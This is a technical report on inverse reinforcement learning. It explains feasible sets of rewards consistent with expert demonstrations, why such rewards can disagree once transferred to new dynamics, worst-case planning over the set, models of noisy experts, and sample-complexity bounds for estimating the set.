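# Feasible reward sets and worst-case planning over every reward consistent with demonstrations

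## Why do many rewards explain the same behaviour, and why does that matter in a new environment?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what an agent is trying to achieve from what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which scores each thing that can happen, and an algorithm looks for behaviour with a high total score. IRL instead starts with demonstrations from an "expert" and infers the reward function from them. Ng and Russell (2000) had two uses in mind in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*: apprenticeship learning, where a machine learns a task from examples, and finding out what reward a natural system is optimising.

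A reward function is attractive because it should carry over to a new environment. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) give the example of drivers who demonstrate on a closed test track, while the learned controller must drive on city streets. The drivers' exact movements may be of little use there, but their aims should still apply. However, a great many reward functions explain the same demonstrations equally well. Many methods select one of them. In *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021) instead studied the whole set of rewards compatible with the expert's behaviour, now called the feasible set. One can then look for a policy that does reasonably well in the new environment under every reward in that set, and so under the expert's own reward, whichever that is.

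### Policies, returns and regret

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities (the chance of each next state, given the current state and action), a starting state, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and a reward function r. Many papers let the reward depend on the state and action, written r(s, a), and some let it depend on the next state as well, written r(s, a, s′). In this section, "environment" means all of this except the reward, and "dynamics" means the transition probabilities. The expert gave the demonstrations in the source environment, and the learned policy will act in the target environment.

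A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Running it produces a sequence of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and the policy's return is the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. The value V^π(s) is the return when the agent starts in state s. The Q function, Q^π(s, a), is the return when the agent starts in s, takes action a first and then follows π. The advantage, A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s), is how much return the agent gains or loses by departing from the policy once. V*, Q* and A* denote these quantities for an optimal policy. A* is zero for optimal actions and negative for all others, and its size is the return lost by taking the action once and behaving optimally afterwards.

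Later sections rely on two more quantities, the occupancy measure and regret. The occupancy measure of a policy is how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The policy's return is the sum of these entries, each multiplied by the corresponding reward. The occupancy measure depends only on the environment and the policy, so once it is known, computing the policy's return under a thousand candidate rewards takes a thousand weighted sums and no further simulation. Regret is the best return achievable under a given reward minus the chosen policy's return under that same reward.

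In the small example used throughout, the expert in the source environment chooses one of three outcomes, A, B or C, and is certain to get it. The outcomes have rewards a, b and c, each between 0 and 1. The task then ends, so discounting has no effect. The expert chooses A. An observer knows the environment and the expert's choice, but not a, b or c.

### Why the inverse problem has no unique answer

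If the expert behaves optimally, one reward that fits is a = b = c = 0. Every choice, including A, is then optimal, and the same holds in any environment, because all behaviour earns zero. Ng and Russell used the term "degeneracy" for the general problem that a large set of rewards makes the observed policy optimal. They addressed it with heuristics that favour rewards under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by a wide margin. These give a sensible-looking answer, but the preference for wide margins comes from the analyst and has no support in the demonstrations.

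Rescaling also creates ambiguity. Multiplying a reward by any positive constant multiplies every return by that constant, so the ranking of policies does not change.

Shaping is less obvious. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, attached an arbitrary number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state, and added the discounted change in potential to the reward for each transition:

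r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Along a trajectory, the first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) to the return, and the second adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). The γΦ(s₁) terms cancel, as do the matching terms from later steps, leaving only −Φ(s₀). Every policy that starts in s₀ therefore loses the same amount, and whichever policy was best remains best. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, apart from positive rescaling, any other transformation can yield suboptimal policies unless one assumes more about the environment.

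In a single known environment, an optimal expert's behaviour constrains the reward even less, because it shows which action has zero advantage but not how far the others fall short. In the running example, the rewards (a, b, c) = (1, 0.6, 0.2) give the three choices optimal advantages of 0, −0.4 and −0.8, while the rewards (1, 0, 0.8) give 0, −1 and −0.2. C is much worse than A under the first reward and only slightly worse under the second, but an optimal expert chooses A every time under both.

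A million demonstrations of A would not identify the reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that the reward remains unidentifiable even with perfect information about optimal behaviour, and they trace this observation to a 1998 paper by Russell.

### Copying the expert in place

This ambiguity does little harm to a learner that stays in the source environment. The expert's policy is optimal under every reward in the feasible set, which includes the expert's own reward, so a learner that copies the policy has zero regret without knowing which reward is the expert's. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses a similar idea. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Its algorithm may not recover the expert's weights, but it returns a policy that performs about as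 well as the expert's under the expert's unknown reward.

Copying the policy is safe in the same environment, but planning afresh with an arbitrary reward from the feasible set may not be. A planner that uses a = b = c = 0 may well choose C. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out when replanning in the same environment is safe. Any reward that fits has the right optimal policies if the expert is known to give positive probability to every optimal action, but this is not guaranteed if the expert may be following only one of several optimal policies.

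### What changes in the target environment

In the target environment of the example, three new actions are available. Action x gives A or B with equal chance, y gives B, and z gives C. There is nothing to copy, because no action delivers A for certain. The planner needs returns. The occupancy of x over the outcomes (A, B, C) is (½, ½, 0), so its return is (a + b)/2; y returns b and z returns c. The two rewards from before now part company:

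| Reward (a, b, c) | Expert's choice in the source | Return of x | Return of y | Return of z | Best action in the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.6, 0.2) | A | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | x |
| (1, 0, 0.8) | A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.8 | z |

A planner that adopts the first reward when the expert's reward is the second will play x and have a regret of 0.3. The opposite mistake results in a regret of 0.6. The planner's choice depends on the size of the gap between A and C, which did not affect the expert's choice.

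Shaping goes wrong for a different reason, a change in the dynamics. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) consider a learner that stores a shaped reward as a function of state and action only. The stored reward then includes the potential of the state that the action led to in the source environment. If the same action leads to a different state in the target environment, the next step subtracts that state's potential instead. The terms no longer cancel, and the remainder distorts the ranking of policies.

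Skalse and Abate give an example in which two rewards that fit the same behaviour in the source environment are exactly opposed in the target. An agent moves on a grid whose edges wrap around. In the source, the agent slips, so the action "right" moves it right, up-right or down-right with equal chance, and the other actions slip likewise. In the target, it does not slip. The following numbers fit their description. The first reward gives 3 for a step straight right, −3 for a step straight left, and 0 for other steps. The second gives −3 for a step straight right and 3 for either diagonal step to the right, with the signs reversed for steps to the left. In the source, both rewards average 1 for "right", −1 for "left" and 0 for "up" and "down", so no behaviour there can distinguish them. In the target, the first makes it best to keep going right and the second makes it best to keep going left.

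They prove that the problem extends beyond grids. The result covers experts who are optimal or who follow either of the two standard models of noisy optimality, when rewards can depend on the next state. If the source and target dynamics differ in even one state, demonstrations from the source cannot guarantee a reward with the right optimal policies in the target. Rewards that fit the same demonstrations can be a distance of 1 apart in the target, the maximum on a 0-to-1 scale that tracks worst-case regret.

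Changing the discount factor causes the same problem. Suppose an agent can go straight to a final state or stop once on the way, and we add 90 to the reward for reaching the stop and subtract 100 from the reward for leaving it. At γ = 0.9, the later loss is discounted to 90, so the two changes cancel. At γ = 0.8, it is discounted to 80, so the detour is worth 10 more than under the original reward. Larger changes in the same ratio could outweigh any original preference for the direct route.

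These results concern guarantees over an unrestricted class of rewards and leave open how much goes wrong in ordinary cases. Fu and colleagues tested this by training agents in a small maze with a wall that the agent had to pass on the left, then moving the opening to the right. When the learned reward could depend on the action as well as the state, the agent still took the old, now blocked path. They also trained a simulated four-legged robot to run, then shrank and disabled two of its legs. A policy copied from the intact robot did not move the altered robot forward at all and scored −58.8, while a policy trained on the true reward in the altered body scored 315.5. Their own method, which restricts the learned reward to depend on the state alone, scored 130.3. With two tasks and five runs each, these experiments illustrate the problem more than they measure it.

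Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) test this more systematically in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, using random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Their experts are slightly noisy, following a policy that trades reward against randomness. They fitted a reward to 100 demonstrations from one environment, planned with it in 1,000 unseen environments and recorded the largest regret, which averaged 0.18. Copying the expert's policy without inferring a reward did somewhat better, at 0.15. When the 100 demonstrations were spread evenly over ten environments that differed strongly from one another, the fitted reward's regret fell to 0.03. The benefit was much smaller when the ten were a mix of similar and dissimilar environments (0.20, against 0.24 from one environment). Their theory explains this pattern by dividing the error in a new environment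 into two parts. One part shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. The other comes from aspects of the reward that the source environments give no information about, so more demonstrations from those environments do not reduce it.

### Three ways to respond

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, sort the existing responses into three groups. A planner can pick one reward that fits and plan with it, which works if the pick happens to be a good one. It can plan for the worst case by choosing the policy whose largest regret over the feasible set is as small as possible. Or it can weight the rewards and minimise the average regret. They consider picking one reward overly optimistic, and the worst-case rule potentially too conservative as well as hard to compute. These criticisms favour the method they develop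 in the paper, which is a form of averaging. A few months earlier, in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) had argued for maximising performance under the worst reward in the set.

The rest of this report focuses on worst-case planning, which, unlike its main alternative, averaging, needs no weights on the rewards. This is useful when the demonstrations are the only information about the expert. Worst-case planning does need a bound on the rewards, such as the interval from 0 to 1 in the example. Without one, any reward that fits the demonstrations can be scaled up to make the regret it implies arbitrarily large.

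## Which rewards belong to the feasible set?

A reward belongs to the feasible set if the demonstrated behaviour fits it under an assumed model of the expert. The simplest model is an expert who behaves optimally. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the set for such an expert in tasks that last a fixed number of steps, H, without discounting. Rewards, values and policies may change from one step to the next, so each carries a step number h. A reward r is feasible if the expert's advantage under r satisfies

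A^E_h(s, a) ≤ 0 for every state s, action a and step h.

Under a feasible reward, no single departure from the expert's policy raises the return. Several departures together can't raise it either, because we can turn any other policy into the expert's by replacing its choices one step at a time, from the last step back to the first. No replacement lowers the return, so no other policy has a higher return than the expert's.

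We can use the condition to test a candidate reward, but it does not yet show what the rewards that pass have in common. A formula that generates them is more useful for that.

### A formula for every feasible reward

The Q function splits into the immediate reward and the expected value of the next state: Q_h(s, a) = r_h(s, a) + E[V_{h+1}(s′)]. The advantage is Q_h(s, a) − V_h(s), so

r_h(s, a) = V_h(s) − E[V_{h+1}(s′)] + advantage.

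The value of a state is the average of Q over the actions that the expert plays there, so the expert's own actions have an average advantage of zero. None of them can have a positive advantage, so each has an advantage of exactly zero. Every other action has an advantage of zero or less. Writing A_h(s, a) ≥ 0 for the size of that loss (the advantage with its sign reversed) gives the explicit form:

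r_h(s, a) = V_h(s) − E[V_{h+1}(s′)] − A_h(s, a)·1{the expert never plays a in s at step h}

The symbol 1{…} equals 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise.

Conversely, every reward r that the formula produces from any numbers V_h(s), with V_{H+1} = 0, and any non-negative numbers A_h(s, a) is feasible. At the last step, the expert's action earns V_H(s) and no action earns more. One step earlier, the expert's action earns V_{H−1}(s) − E[V_H(s′)] immediately and an average of E[V_H(s′)] afterwards, for a total of V_{H−1}(s), and again no action does better. Repeating this argument back to the first step shows that the expert is optimal and that V gives the expert's values. Metelli and colleagues introduced the explicit form in 2021 for discounted tasks, where γ multiplies the expected next value. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi,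 2022) extended it to tasks of fixed length.

The V terms are a form of reward shaping. With the potential Φ = −V, the shaping formula of Ng, Harada and Russell adds V(s) − γV(s′) to the reward, and the explicit form contains the same expression averaged over next states. V can therefore take any values. The average uses the source environment's dynamics, so the V terms may not cancel in the target environment.

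The A term penalizes actions that the expert never takes, and each penalty can also be any size from zero up. Apart from shaping, a feasible reward consists only of these penalties.

Knowing an optimal expert's policy perfectly fixes the signs of the penalties but does not reduce the dimension of the set of possible rewards. With n states and m actions, a reward that does not change over time has nm entries. If the expert always plays the same action in a given state, the formula has n free values and n(m − 1) free penalties, which also total nm.

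The running example has one decision and no next state, so V = a and the penalties on B and C are a − b and a − c.

### The set in the example

Since the penalties cannot be negative, the feasible set in the example consists of all rewards with a ≥ b and a ≥ c, where each entry lies between 0 and 1. Plotted in three dimensions, it is a pyramid. Its tip is at (0, 0, 0), and its base is the square where a = 1. It has five corners:

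| Corner (a, b, c) | What the expert would care about |
|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | Nothing: no outcome has any value |
| (1, 0, 0) | Getting A |
| (1, 1, 0) | Avoiding C |
| (1, 0, 1) | Avoiding B |
| (1, 1, 1) | Nothing: all outcomes are equally good |

The pyramid fills a third of the cube of possible rewards because, by symmetry, each of the three outcomes is best in a third of it. Every reward inside the pyramid is a weighted average of its corners. For instance, (1, 0.6, 0.2) equals 0.4 × (1, 0, 0) + 0.4 × (1, 1, 0) + 0.2 × (1, 1, 1). A policy's return is a weighted sum of rewards, so its lowest return over the pyramid occurs at one of the five corners.

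The feasible set is convex in general, so any weighted average of two feasible rewards is also feasible. If the expert's policy earns at least as much as an alternative under both rewards, it also does so under any weighted average of them. Each alternative policy gives one linear inequality on the reward, and the feasible set contains the rewards that satisfy all of these inequalities.

### Occupancy measures and the normal cone

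Those inequalities have a geometric meaning. A list of numbers is the occupancy measure of some policy if its entries are non-negative and the total for each state equals the discounted flow into it from earlier states, plus one if the task starts there. These conditions are linear, so the possible occupancy measures form a polytope, a flat-sided region in many dimensions. In the running example, it is a triangle with corners (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), one for each choice.

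A reward acts as a direction in the same space, and the optimal policies are the points of the polytope that lie furthest in that direction. The feasible set contains every direction in which no point lies further than the expert's. This set is called the normal cone at the expert's point, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) uses it to describe the feasible set.

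An expert who always chooses A sits at a corner of the triangle, where the cone is wide and contains every reward with a ≥ b and a ≥ c. An expert who sometimes chooses A and sometimes B sits on an edge, where only rewards with a = b ≥ c remain. An expert who uses all three options sits inside the triangle, where only rewards with a = b = c remain. How often the expert uses each option makes no difference, because an optimal expert plays an action with positive probability only if that action is optimal (Metelli et al., 2023).

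Checking every alternative policy directly would take far too long. With 10 states and 4 actions there are already over a million policies that never randomise. The theory of linear programming, which optimises a linear quantity subject to linear constraints, provides a shortcut. In the form that Kim and colleagues use, a reward r is feasible if one can find a number v(s) for each state such that

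v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γE[v(s′)] for every state and action, and v(s₀) = the expert's return under r.

The inequalities make v(s₀) an upper limit on what any policy can earn from the start state s₀, and the equation requires the expert to reach that limit. For 10 states and 4 actions, there are 40 inequalities and one equation, all linear in r and v together.

Call v(s) − γE[v(s′)] − r(s, a) the slack of an inequality. If we multiply each slack by the expert's occupancy of that state and action and add the results, the flow conditions make the total equal v(s₀) minus the expert's return, and this difference is zero. No slack is negative, so the slack can be positive only in states the expert never visits or for actions the expert never takes. This recovers the explicit formula, where the slack is the penalty A and v corresponds to V.

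### Degenerate rewards

If every penalty is zero, the reward consists of shaping alone and every policy is optimal. These rewards are feasible whatever the expert does, because the normal cone at any point of the polytope contains them. Constant rewards are the most familiar case, and in the example they lie on the line from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1).

Requiring each unused action to be worse than the expert's by some fixed margin would exclude degenerate rewards, but it would also exclude the true reward of an expert who chose A over an equally good B. Keeping the degenerate rewards is the cautious choice if the set must contain the expert's reward.

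### Why the set needs a bound

Feasible rewards can be scaled up without limit, and a policy's regret grows with them. In their paper on reward centroids, Lazzati and Metelli show that in some problems this makes every policy's worst-case regret infinite, so minimising it gives no way to distinguish good policies from bad ones.

In the running example, suppose that rewards can be as large as k. Under the feasible reward (k, k, 0), a planner that plays z with probability p in the target environment has a regret of kp. Under (k, 0, k), action z earns k, x earns k/2 and y earns nothing, so a planner that plays x or y with total probability q has a regret of at least kq/2. At least one of p and q is positive, so the worst-case regret of every policy grows without limit as k grows.

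A common remedy is to keep each entry of the reward within a fixed interval, such as 0 to 1 or −1 to 1. The resulting set is still convex. Bounding the reward also bounds V and A. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, neither can exceed the number of steps remaining. But not every bounded choice of V and A gives a reward within the interval, so one must check the reward separately.

Kim and colleagues instead require the entries to be non-negative and sum to 1. In the example, this replaces the pyramid with a flat, four-sided figure with corners (1, 0, 0), (½, ½, 0), (½, 0, ½) and (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). This excludes the all-zero reward but still allows a constant reward, (⅓, ⅓, ⅓).

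Lazzati and Metelli propose a third option, which limits the size of the values and advantages rather than the reward itself, because a box of rewards favours some policies over others. They consider two states with two actions each. In the first state, one action stays and the other moves to the second state, which the agent can never leave. If all four deterministic policies were treated equally, each would be optimal for one quarter of the rewards in the box. But when the discount factor is close to 1, each policy that stays in the first state is optimal for only one sixth. Staying is optimal only if its reward exceeds both rewards in the second state, while moving is optimal if either of those two rewards is the largest. With suitably chosen limits on values and advantages, all four policies get equal shares.

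This unevenness directly affects methods that average over the set. Its consequences for worst-case planning are less clear, as the paper notes, but the choice of bound does affect which reward is worst.

### States the expert never visits

The first definition above requires the expert's policy to be optimal in every state, but demonstrations show what the expert does only in the states it visits. *Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) therefore requires only that the expert achieve the highest possible return from the start. Every reward that satisfies the first definition also satisfies this one, and the two sets are the same if the expert visits every state.

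A small example shows how the two definitions differ. In the first state, action L ends the task, while R earns no reward and leads to a second state, where the agent chooses u or w and the task ends. The expert takes L, so the demonstrations never show that it would choose u in the second state. The older definition requires r(L) ≥ r(u) ≥ r(w), while the newer one requires only that r(L) be at least as large as both r(u) and r(w). If r(L) = 1, r(u) = 0.2 and r(w) = 0.7, the reward is feasible under the newer definition but not the older one, and no number of demonstrations could justify excluding it.

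Rewards in unvisited states still matter. If r(L) were 0.5 in this case, the expert could have earned 0.7 by going right and choosing w, so the reward would not be feasible. Comparing L only with going right and then choosing u would miss this. Lazzati and colleagues prove that it is enough to test departures that begin in states the expert visits, as long as the test covers every possible way of behaving in the other states. The test therefore does not require knowing what the expert would do in those other states, but it does require knowing their dynamics, which a fixed dataset may not contain.

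The linear program already describes the newer, larger set. Its equation constrains only the return from the start, so in an unvisited state it allows a penalty on any action, including the one the expert would have chosen.

### Other models of the expert

Human experts make mistakes, so a model that allows for them is often more realistic. One such model assumes that the expert's return is at most t below the best possible. Lazzati and Metelli include the resulting set of rewards in their paper on robustness, alongside the set for an optimal expert. If the expert always chooses A, the conditions in the running example become b ≤ a + t and c ≤ a + t. With t = 0.1, the set grows from 33% to 43% of the cube. It remains convex but is no longer a cone, because it contains the reward (0, 0.1, 0) but not five times that reward. So t is meaningful only once the scale of the rewards is fixed.

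*Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) also considers an expert whose shortfall lies between a lower limit L and an upper limit U. A positive lower limit removes the degenerate rewards, since nobody can fall short when all policies are equally good. But the feasible set is then no longer convex. If an expert who chooses A is known to lose at least 0.3, then (0, 0.3, 0) and (0, 0, 0.3) are both feasible. Their average, (0, 0.15, 0.15), is not, because under it the expert loses only 0.15.

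Two further models treat an expert's inconsistency as information. A maximum causal entropy expert maximises return plus a bonus for randomness, with a weight λ on the bonus. A Boltzmann expert chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q*(s, a)/β), so better actions are more likely and a larger β means more noise. Lazzati and Metelli write out the feasible sets for both, assuming that the expert visits every state:

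- Maximum causal entropy: r(s, a) = V(s) − γE[V(s′)] + λ log π(a|s)
- Boltzmann: r(s, a) = V(s) − γE[V(s′)] + β log(π(a|s) / max π(·|s))

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the expert plays a in s, and max π(·|s) is the probability of the expert's most common action there. The shaping terms are still free, but the expert's choice frequencies determine the penalties, which leaves n free numbers instead of nm. The two formulas differ because a maximum causal entropy expert counts the bonus for its own future randomness, while a Boltzmann expert values each action as if it would behave optimally afterwards. With a single decision, the difference is a constant, which V absorbs.

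The next table compares the models in the running example for two experts. One always chooses A, and the other chooses A 70% of the time, B 20% and C 10%. Both λ and β are 0.4.

| Assumed expert | Rewards that fit "always A" | Rewards that fit 70/20/10 |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | a ≥ b and a ≥ c | a = b = c |
| At most t suboptimal | b ≤ a + t and c ≤ a + t | max(a, b, c) − (0.7a + 0.2b + 0.1c) ≤ t |
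| Maximum causal entropy | None | a − b ≈ 0.50 and a − c ≈ 0.78 |
| Boltzmann | None | a − b ≈ 0.50 and a − c ≈ 0.78 |

If an optimal expert chooses 70/20/10, it must be indifferent between all three outcomes. Under either noisy model, the same choices imply that the expert prefers A to B and B to C by known amounts. The feasible rewards under these models form a short line segment from about (0.78, 0.28, 0) to (1, 0.50, 0.22). Action x is the best choice in the target environment for every reward on that segment, so the remaining ambiguity does no harm there. "Always A" fits neither noisy model, because only an infinite gap in reward would make the other choices impossible.

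This precision depends on both the size and the form of the noise. With λ = 1 the gap between A and C would be 1.95, so no reward between 0 and 1 would fit. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the entropy bonus allows the reward to be identified up to shaping, but that this generally fails with other bonuses or when the expert must also obey safety constraints. One reason is that the entropy bonus makes the expert try every action at least occasionally. Some other bonuses leave certain actions unused, and the demonstrations again don't determine the size of the penalty on an unused action.

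The definition also extends to several agents whose policies form a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2024) derives a similar formula for each agent's reward. However, a single observed equilibrium does not constrain the rewards for outcomes that arise only when two or more agents deviate together.

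If the learner assumes the wrong model of the expert, the feasible set may not contain the expert's true reward. In *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory*, Çelikok, van de Meent and Oliehoek (2024) describe a ship's captain who can sail to ports worth 10, 5 or 1, past dangerous waters that carry a penalty of 100. The captain prefers the best port but is prone to steering errors, so he takes a more forgiving route to the second-best. A learner who assumes the expert is optimal will exclude the captain's true reward, because under that reward only the direct route to the best port is optimal. More demonstrations do not correct this. A policy that performs well under every reward in the learner's set is therefore not guaranteed to perform well under the captain's.

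## How many samples does it take to estimate the set when the learner can query the environment?

The feasible set depends on the source environment's dynamics and the expert's policy, and a learner usually has to estimate both. The most convenient tool is a generative model, a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action the learner chooses. Most of the theory also assumes that the learner can query the expert's action in any state, so each sample is a next state and an expert action. Without a simulator, the learner has only a forward model, so it must start every run from an initial state and learns only about the states it reaches.

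In either case, the learner can estimate the transition probability to each next state as the share of samples in which that state came up. It then computes the feasible set as if these estimates were exact. With enough samples, the estimated set should be close to the true one.

### The distance between two sets

Metelli and colleagues (2023) measure the distance between two rewards as the largest difference between them at any state, action and step. To compare the true set of rewards with the estimated set, they find the distance from each reward in the true set to the nearest reward in the estimated set, and take the largest of these distances. They then do the same starting from the estimated set. The Hausdorff distance between the sets is the larger of the two results.

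Both directions matter to a planner. If some reward in the true set has no close counterpart in the estimated set, the planner may ignore the expert's actual reward. If the estimated set contains rewards far from every true one, the planner guards against possibilities that the expert's behaviour rules out. Lindner and colleagues compare these two requirements to recall and precision.

Suppose in the running example that choosing B delivers B only 90% of the time and C otherwise. The expert's choice of A then implies a ≥ 0.9b + 0.1c instead of a ≥ b. A learner that tries B ten times has a 35% chance of never seeing C and wrongly concluding that a ≥ b. The reward (0.9, 1, 0) belongs to the true set, because choosing A and choosing B both return 0.9, but not to the estimated set. The nearest reward in the estimated set is (0.95, 0.95, 0), at a distance of 0.05, and no other reward in the true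 set is further from the estimated set. Every reward in the estimated set is also in the true set, so the Hausdorff distance is 0.05.

A method has a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee if the Hausdorff distance is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of samples this takes depends on the numbers of states S, actions A (not the outcome A) and steps H. Metelli and colleagues let rewards range from −1 to 1.

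### Why small errors in the dynamics move the set only a little

The explicit formula for feasible rewards makes the effect of an estimation error easy to trace. Every reward in the true set is generated by some values V and penalties. Putting the same values and penalties into the formula with the estimated dynamics gives a new reward that fits the expert in the estimated environment, because the formula produces only feasible rewards. If the learner knows which actions the expert plays, the two rewards differ only in the expected value of the next state. No value can exceed the number of steps remaining, so the difference at step h is at most H − h times the error in the next-state probabilities, summed over next states.

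The new reward may fall slightly outside the interval from −1 to 1. If it overshoots by e, dividing the whole reward by 1 + e brings it back, and rescaling does not affect feasibility. Metelli and colleagues conclude that the Hausdorff distance is at most 2ρ/(1 + ρ). Here ρ is the largest value, over all states, actions and steps, of

(H − h + 1) × (summed error in the next-state probabilities + 1 if the learner is wrong about whether the expert ever plays the action).

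In a 12-step task, a summed error of at most about 0.0044 everywhere guarantees a distance of 0.1. In *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (2023), Zhao, Wang and Bai use the pairing in this argument to define a separate error measure. It compares the rewards that the same values and penalties generate.

The last term in ρ can require many samples. If an optimal expert chooses B even once in a hundred times, then a = b. A learner that has seen only A will keep the reward (1, 0, 0), which is ½ away from the nearest reward with a = b. If the learner knows that the expert never randomises, one query for each state and step is enough. Otherwise, Metelli and colleagues assume a known minimum probability for every action the expert plays and prove that the number of samples needed grows without limit as this minimum approaches zero. With a minimum of 1%,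 10 states, 12 steps and δ = 1/32, their bound requires about 5,200 samples even if the learner knows the dynamics.

### When the set is unstable

The argument above requires adjusting the reward separately for each action and step. Many IRL methods do not allow this, and neither does the running example, where rewards depend only on the outcome. Metelli and colleagues show that for such restricted rewards, the estimated set can be far from the true one no matter how small the error in the dynamics is.

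Their state-only example can be restated with two outcomes, A and B. The expert picks a lottery that gives A with probability 0.51 and B otherwise, and turns down a lottery with even chances. This implies a ≥ b, where a and b are the rewards for A and B. If the learner estimates the 0.51 as 0.49, it concludes that b ≥ a. The reward a = 1, b = 0 belongs to the true set, but the nearest reward in the estimated set is a = b = ½. The distance is half the width of the allowed interval, and it would be just as large if the true and estimated probabilities were 0.5001 and 0.4999.

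If rewards could also depend on the action, the learner could keep a = 1 and b = 0 and add 0.01 for picking the first lottery. This would offset the lottery's apparent disadvantage, so the estimated set would contain a reward very close to the original. The learner can't do this when rewards depend only on outcomes. If both lotteries are even, every reward on outcomes is feasible, but any estimate other than exactly one half excludes half of them, no matter how many samples it is based on.

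This is awkward for transfer, because restricting the reward to states is what helped in Fu and colleagues' robot experiment. Metelli and colleagues find the same instability in two other common restrictions. If the reward must stay the same over time, the distance can be at least ¼ no matter how small the error is. If every unused action must be worse than the expert's by a fixed margin, the estimated set can be empty, because a margin that is possible under the true dynamics may be slightly too large for any bounded reward under the estimated dynamics.

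These are worst cases, which arise when the expert's options have nearly the same outcomes, so a small error reverses an inequality. In the earlier variant, where choosing B sometimes delivered C, the rewards also depended only on outcomes, but the error in the set was modest because A and B remained clearly different options.

### How many samples any method needs

For unrestricted rewards, Metelli and colleagues prove a lower bound. For every method with a PAC guarantee, there is a problem on which it needs, on average, a number of samples of order

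(H³SA/ε²) × (log(1/δ) + S).

The proof combines two families of hard problems, one for each term in the second bracket.

The log(1/δ) term comes from the difficulty of detecting a small bias in a transition probability. In one family of problems, every action in a certain state leads to either s₊ or s₋, where the agent stays until the end of the episode. The two outcomes are equally likely, except that one action, which the expert never takes, may lead to s₊ with probability ½ + e. A reward that makes s₊ worse than s₋ and gives this action a slightly higher immediate reward than the expert's action is feasible only if the bias exists. Without the bias, the expert should have taken the action with the higher immediate reward.

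The bias affects the rewards in all remaining steps, so it moves the feasible set by e(H − h). To keep its error below ε, the learner must therefore detect a bias of about 2ε/(H − h). With ten steps remaining and ε = 0.1, it must distinguish a 52% chance from a 50% chance, which takes at least 650 tries on average when δ = 1/32. In general, the number of tries grows with log(1/δ)/e², which means it grows with H² log(1/δ)/ε². The biased action could be in any state and at any step, which multiplies the total by SAH.

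The S term comes from problems in which each action can lead to many states. The expert's action reaches them all with equal probability. Every other action makes each of them slightly more or less likely, in a pattern unknown to the learner. The number of clearly different patterns grows exponentially with S, and each pattern has feasible rewards that are not feasible under the others. The learner has to identify the whole pattern, which takes a number of samples proportional to S for each state, action and step.

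If the dynamics are the same at every step, the learner can pool its samples across steps, and H³ falls to H².

### Uniform sampling

Uniform sampling, a simple method, matches this rate up to logarithmic factors. In each round, it queries every combination of state, action and step once and updates the estimated probabilities. It then computes an upper bound on the Hausdorff distance and stops when this bound falls below ε. The bound comes from the stability result, with a statistical bound in place of the unknown error in the probabilities.

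This statistical bound also contains S, because estimating the whole set requires the correct average over next states for every possible V, which amounts to knowing the entire distribution of next states. To estimate a single reward, the learner would need the correct average for only one particular V.

Both bounds are large even for a tiny task. With 10 states, 4 actions, 12 steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 1/32, the stated lower bound is about 25,000 samples and the upper bound is about 7.2 billion, or 15 million for each of the 480 combinations of state, action and step. The upper bound is almost 290,000 times the lower. The constants in front of the formulas (8 for the upper bound and 1/1024 for the lower) account for a factor of about 8,000, and the remaining terms account for a factor of 35.

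The lower figure is somewhat too high for a task this small, because Metelli and colleagues prove the part that contains S only for tasks with at least 16 states and 131 steps. Without that part, the lower bound is a little under 12,000. Uniform sampling would actually make the billions of queries in the upper figure, because its stopping rule depends only on the number of samples, not on what they turn out to be.

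Matching rates therefore show how the difficulty grows. Halving ε quadruples the number of samples, and so does doubling the number of states S once S dominates log(1/δ). These rates are little help in estimating how many samples a particular task needs. A method that queries every state separately also can't be used when there are too many states to list.

### What an error in the reward costs in the target environment

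If two rewards differ by at most ε everywhere, any policy's return over H steps differs by at most Hε between them. A planner that uses the wrong reward may overrate its own policy by up to Hε and underrate the best policy by up to the same amount, so its regret is at most 2Hε. Metelli and colleagues prove this for the source environment, but the argument does not depend on the dynamics, so it also applies to a target environment with the same states and actions, with H as the number of steps there.

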